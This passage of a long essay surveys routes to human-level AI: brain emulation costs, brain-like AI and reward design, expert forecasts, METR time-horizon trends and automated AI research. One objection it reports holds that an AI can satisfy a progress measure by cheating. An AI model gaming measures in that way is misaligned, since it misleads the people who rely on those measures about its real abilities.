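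At the middle figure of $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of human-equivalent work, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

These numbers are rough. The author used Claude for many of the calculations, and Claude wrote most of the text in the appendices that contain them. The post also uses current chip prices, which makes sense for an emulation in the next few years but not for one in the late 2040s. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the price of an hour of emulated work would fall to $200 in about 11 to 15 years. But cheaper chips would help engineered AI just as much, so they wouldn't necessarily make emulations competitive.

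### Would emulation research speed up AI?

Some AI safety researchers would welcome a finished emulation but oppose the research that leads to it, because they expect a project to reproduce parts of the brain long before it can reproduce a whole one. Suppose a team had a good working model of a mouse's cortex, the outer part of the brain. The team would still be far from emulating a person, but an AI company could take the model's learning rule, make the network much larger, and use gradient descent to fill in whatever the team hadn't measured. These researchers worry that the result might be a powerful AI that wasn't a copy of anyone.

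*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that work on brain emulation would have only a tiny effect on AI development, because AI has borrowed so little from neuroscience. In the post's list of major deep learning inventions, only the neural network and the convolutional network drew strongly on neuroscience. Sutton's temporal-difference learning came from psychology and mathematics, and evidence that the brain's dopamine signals work in a similar way appeared nearly a decade later. Backpropagation and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, drew nothing from neuroscience.

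The post therefore attributes about 3% of future AI progress to neuroscience. It estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21%, so the investment would bring human-level AI closer by about 0.8 days for every year it would otherwise take.

That seems reasonable for ordinary neuroscience, but the people who worry about emulation have a rare discovery in mind. The post also considers this case, assuming a 20% chance per decade of an insight that saves five years. That would save an average of one year in ten, which raises the 3% to 10% and the 0.8 days to about 2.6. But the calculation still assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to produce the insight than any other dollar spent on neuroscience. Emulation researchers have to find out how brains learn quickly and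 remember for years, which critics say today's models can't do. If a dollar spent on their work were ten times as likely to produce the insight, the figure would be nearly a month per year. An effect that large would be worth worrying about, though the estimate multiplies several guesses together.

### Could AI make emulation possible?

AI is more likely to speed up emulation than the reverse. Software already does much of the work of tracing neurons, and a very capable AI could also design the experiments and write the simulations. It couldn't make cells grow faster. The post considers what would happen if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow, and estimates how long the physical steps would take:

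- Finding the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, since lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature.
- Scanning and testing at least one mouse brain would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Together these come to 7 to 20 months, and the fastest schedule would need about $10 billion of equipment. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work that much before then, because dozens of its steps depend on one another and many require hands-on skill with delicate tissue.

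In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson did the opposite calculation. He supposed that ems arrived when other AI was halfway to human level, with about 150 years of research left at the usual pace. The economy would normally double ten times in that period, so if an em economy doubled every month, the same progress would take ten months. Hanson and the post's author disagree about which technology will come first, but on both calculations the second could follow within a year or two.

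Emulation would have a better chance if engineered AI stalled. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about 100,000-fold in four years, then slow sharply once a single cluster cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Koene concludes that if AI hasn't reached human level by then, the missing ideas may have to come from the brain, so researchers should start looking for them now. That is a sensible hedge, although AI has shown no sign of stalling so far. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would also give emulation more time, but according to the 2026 post, such a ban is unlikely.

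### Borrowing the brain's methods

Koene mainly wants to learn how the different parts of the brain work together, which might not require a finished emulation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has spent years studying what would happen if engineers copied only the brain's methods. He thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout. A separate set of regions, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains people's innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion. In reinforcement-learning terms, the Steering Subsystem supplies the rewards and the cortex learns how to get them.

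Byrnes considers it impractical to copy the brain without understanding it. He says that simulating every transistor in the 1972 video game *Pong* would be too slow for real-time play even on the fastest modern computer, yet the game is trivial to program for anyone who knows its rules. Likewise, an engineer who understood the cortex's learning method could run it without simulating every cell.

He does want brain maps, but for safety research. The Steering Subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons with different jobs, and by his estimate biologists carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years, but a map could show which ones to study first. He doubts that a map would help companies build more capable AI, since it would mostly show what an animal has learned rather than how it learns. This answers the worry about emulation research only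 where it concerns mapping. Measurements of how synapses change would be far more useful to someone building a brain-like AI.

Byrnes describes a brain much like the agent Sutton wants to build. Both have rewards and a model of the world, plan ahead, and keep learning throughout their lives. If one method runs the whole cortex, that would also support Sutton's advice to build in ways of discovering things rather than the discoveries themselves.

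Sutton and Byrnes differ most over reward. Sutton concentrates on how an agent should learn to get reward, and his designs mostly start from a reward already chosen by somebody. Byrnes complains that nearly everyone in reinforcement learning does the same. He thinks the choice of reward will largely determine whether a brain-like AI is kind or dangerous, and that companies could build a very capable one without solving the problem of which reward to choose.

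They also look for the learning method in different places. Byrnes studies neuroscience, while Sutton takes inspiration from animal behaviour and tests his ideas on computers. They could still find the same method. If Oak Lab finds a rule that lets a network learn for years without forgetting, biologists may later discover something like it in the cortex, just as they found that dopamine signals resemble the errors computed in temporal-difference learning.

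## When researchers expect human-level AI, and what their dates assume

Sutton's own forecast is about understanding intelligence, which may not happen at the same time as building human-level AI. Companies have built language models without fully understanding them, and even a good theory of intelligence might take years to turn into a working system. *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* ("When will the 'era of experience' have its ChatGPT moment?") (Jin, 2026) reports that at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton gave people a 10% chance of understanding intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Later that day, according to Jin, he told reporters that the industry's median estimate for general intelligence was also 2040, though it could come 10 years sooner or 20 years later.

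Several newer forecasts come from interviews that Patel published in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and has just joined its board, discusses superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) features Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Patel gives his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The latest large survey, from April and May 2026, is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, where superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

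| Who and when (2026) | Event | Probability or date | View of current methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | AI with every human cognitive ability | 50% within the decade | May need one or two breakthroughs |
| LeCun, January | Human-level AI from language models | Never (no date for other methods) | Wants world models learned from video |
| Expert panel, April–May | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at desk work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Varied |
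| Sutton, July | Deep understanding of intelligence | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Weak, and in need of new learning rules |
| Schulman, September | Superintelligence by 2036 | Patel asked why it might not come, not for odds | Improving, but held back by poor judgement |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Good enough to find better methods |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down | Could lead to rapid self-improvement |
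| Kokotajlo, November | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% | Good enough to find better methods |
| Erdil, November | The same event | About 20% | Doubts that AI can speed up its own progress that much |

Only Kokotajlo and Erdil gave odds for the same event. Erdil's median for full automation, which presumably includes physical work, is 2040. Even so, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

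The panel's members forecast when most of them would agree that a commercial system existed that outperformed all but the best tenth of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that this happens before 2100, to which they gave an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls by 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 40%, and it wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median of 2047, with the same condition. Both groups answered before the mathematical results of the autumn.

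A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about method rather than dates. Brodsky reports in *Beyond big models* that most respondents thought deep learning alone wouldn't be enough for human-level AI. The question was about scaling up current approaches, the narrowest of the three meanings of "deep learning alone", so someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect neural networks to reach human-level AI with a different way of learning. Francesca Rossi, a past AAAI president, wants a symbolic component to check a language model's answers. She complained that models that solved Olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic.

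### How a view of method becomes a date

Suppose human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if current methods are sufficient, and a 30% chance if they aren't. These numbers are invented. If *s* is the probability that current methods are sufficient, then

chance by 2035 = *s* × 90% + (1 − *s*) × 30%

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are sufficient gets 45% + 15% = 60%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% gets 9% + 27% = 36%. They agree about everything else, so the difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from their views of current methods.

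Even the doubter puts the chance above one in three, because somebody may find the missing method in time. A forecaster's view of how soon that will happen can affect the date as much as the view that a method is missing. LeCun is more dismissive of language models than Hassabis, but he could reasonably give an earlier date if he were confident that his own approach would work quickly.

### METR's time horizons

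People who expect human-level AI soon often rely on a trend measured by METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. If a model completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of day-long ones, its 50% time horizon is two hours. That figure is the time a person needs for the task, which the model might finish in five minutes.

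The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the wait for any longer horizon would be

months = 3.6 × log₂(target in hours / 27)

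Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 2.6 more doublings, or about 9.5 months, until September 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, until autumn 2028.

The extrapolation doesn't show that AI will be able to do a year of anybody's work by then. A 50% horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, and a company would rarely give a year's work to a model with that failure rate. The tasks are also mostly in software and specified in advance. An employee spends much of a year finding out what needs doing, and uses what they learn along the way to change how they work. A model could complete a well-specified 2,000-hour project and still be poor at both.

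METR has also begun to test judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The measurements are rough for very long tasks, because there are few of them and researchers often have to guess how long a person would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that when METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the newer data and found that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either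 direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test for a possible bias from METR having more skilled people attempt the harder tasks.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as half-hour tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was probably less impressive than it looks. But the best models' time horizons had passed half an hour by March 2025, so this doesn't explain why growth since then has been so fast.

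Growth could also speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common argument that a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a several-week project should also manage one lasting several months. LeCun's formula for compounding errors implies the opposite, unless models recover well from their mistakes.

Finally, a forecaster has to decide what length of task would be enough. Kokotajlo was forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he first thought this would take a horizon of three working years at an 80% success rate, but cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he estimated then, that change alone brings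 the date forward by more than six months. By August he and his colleagues had begun to look for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to fully automated coding.

### Automating the search for better methods

Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts assume that current methods will become good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing, even if those methods can't reach human-level AI themselves. Patel still believes that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, and he points out that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that a year of automated research would then bring as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Kokotajlo likewise expects weaknesses such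 as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly".

If they are right, the dispute over method matters much less for dates. Suppose that, if current methods aren't sufficient, automated research raises the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 30% to 70%. The person who thought current methods were 50% likely to be sufficient now puts the overall chance at 80%, and the doubter puts it at 72%. The gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 8. Sutton could be right about everything language models lack, and human-level AI could still arrive early, with language models doing much of the research.

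Patel's main reason is the success of AI in mathematics. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that AI is automating proof but has hardly shown that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields. He replies that this is a serious limitation for mathematicians, who want understanding, but that AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. An endless supply of small, tested improvements would be worth a great deal to these companies. He also argues that the transformer mostly combined existing ideas and that somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

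This is convincing for improvements to the present recipe but less so for a new way of learning, because people have worked on catastrophic forgetting for decades without finding an obvious combination of old ideas that solves it. According to Patel's account of his September debate with Schulman and others, Charlie O'Neill said that much depends on how far the present recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the best learner is very different, automated researchers, like human ones, could spend a long time improving the wrong design.

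The most detailed outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on an index of many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

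The figure is less certain than that interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Still, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

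Kokotajlo's group made a large change to its forecasts within days because of a single report whose main evidence is secret. In August he had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By this he meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

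Progress at a steady twice the old pace wouldn't produce the sudden leap they expect. If human-level AI had been 20 years away, it would now be ten. A sudden leap requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Suppose the first doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 12 months. If each further doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, there will be six doublings in just under three years, a 64-fold gain. If each takes 30% longer, because researchers have already found the easy improvements, there will be only two in that time, a fourfold gain.

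Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about which of these is closer to the truth. Better AI researchers would find improvements faster, but they would have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that such a loop would last long, and he gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. METR's report can't settle this because it shows that progress has become faster, but it doesn't show that each gain makes the next one easier.

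### Objections to the argument

Schulman thinks the tasks AI does badly will keep limiting the effect of those it does well. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, work that took 100 hours still takes 55, and it would take 50 even if the coding were instant. He describes a cycle in which people call each new model human-level and then, after about a month of use, find it rather dumb. He doesn't know how many more times this will happen.

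AI companies report that the remaining half is shrinking. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

A reader named Cindy Wu objected that improving a measure of progress is easy compared with defining one that an AI can't satisfy by cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that researchers already have good measures. These include a model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

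These are sensible suggestions, but a model can do well on such tests without having the ability they are meant to measure. GPT-6 Astra already learns unfamiliar games faster than most people, at least in ARC-AGI-3, and nobody takes that as proof that it is human-level. METR's experiment also supports Wu, because the models failed to design a useful test of AI. People could keep designing the tests, but then AI research would be only partly automated, and progress would still sometimes depend on how fast they work.

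Wu also thought Patel had downplayed the need for data. Patel paid for a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data had contributed more than better network designs. He finds this somewhat reassuring because the data improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. That reasoning applies to text, but if Sutton and LeCun are right that the missing knowledge comes from acting in the world or watching it, automated researchers would also need robots, cameras and time.

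In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes a milder position than either side. He starts from the observation that extraordinary changes rarely happen, and suspects that self-improvement will be slower and its results more uneven than its proponents expect. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale, and that none is decisive.

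### How earlier forecasts fared

Over the past two years, people who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given a good forecast.

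Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI did it in less than two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had scored 94% by September 2026.

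One of Anthropic's models nearly reached the expert panel's year-end forecast while the survey was still open. The survey, held in April and May, asked about METR's stricter horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and on 8 May METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for the Anthropic model.

Progress in 2025 was a little slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, but it contained many specific predictions that other people could check.

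Some forecasts were accurate, and others expected progress too early. Epoch AI examined a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly about right. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five predictions it considers settled as failed, including that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

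Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how quickly test scores would rise, and have sometimes overestimated how quickly AI would change things outside the tests. Most definitions of human-level AI require both high scores and the ability to do the jobs that the tests only sample, so it is hard to know how to correct today's forecasts. Making every date earlier because AI has beaten its benchmarks assumes that AI will soon be able to do those jobs too.

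Forecasters can also overcorrect for past errors. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when she was working at METR, she thought this was much too conservative because of Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR's figure for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks was up to 27 hours.
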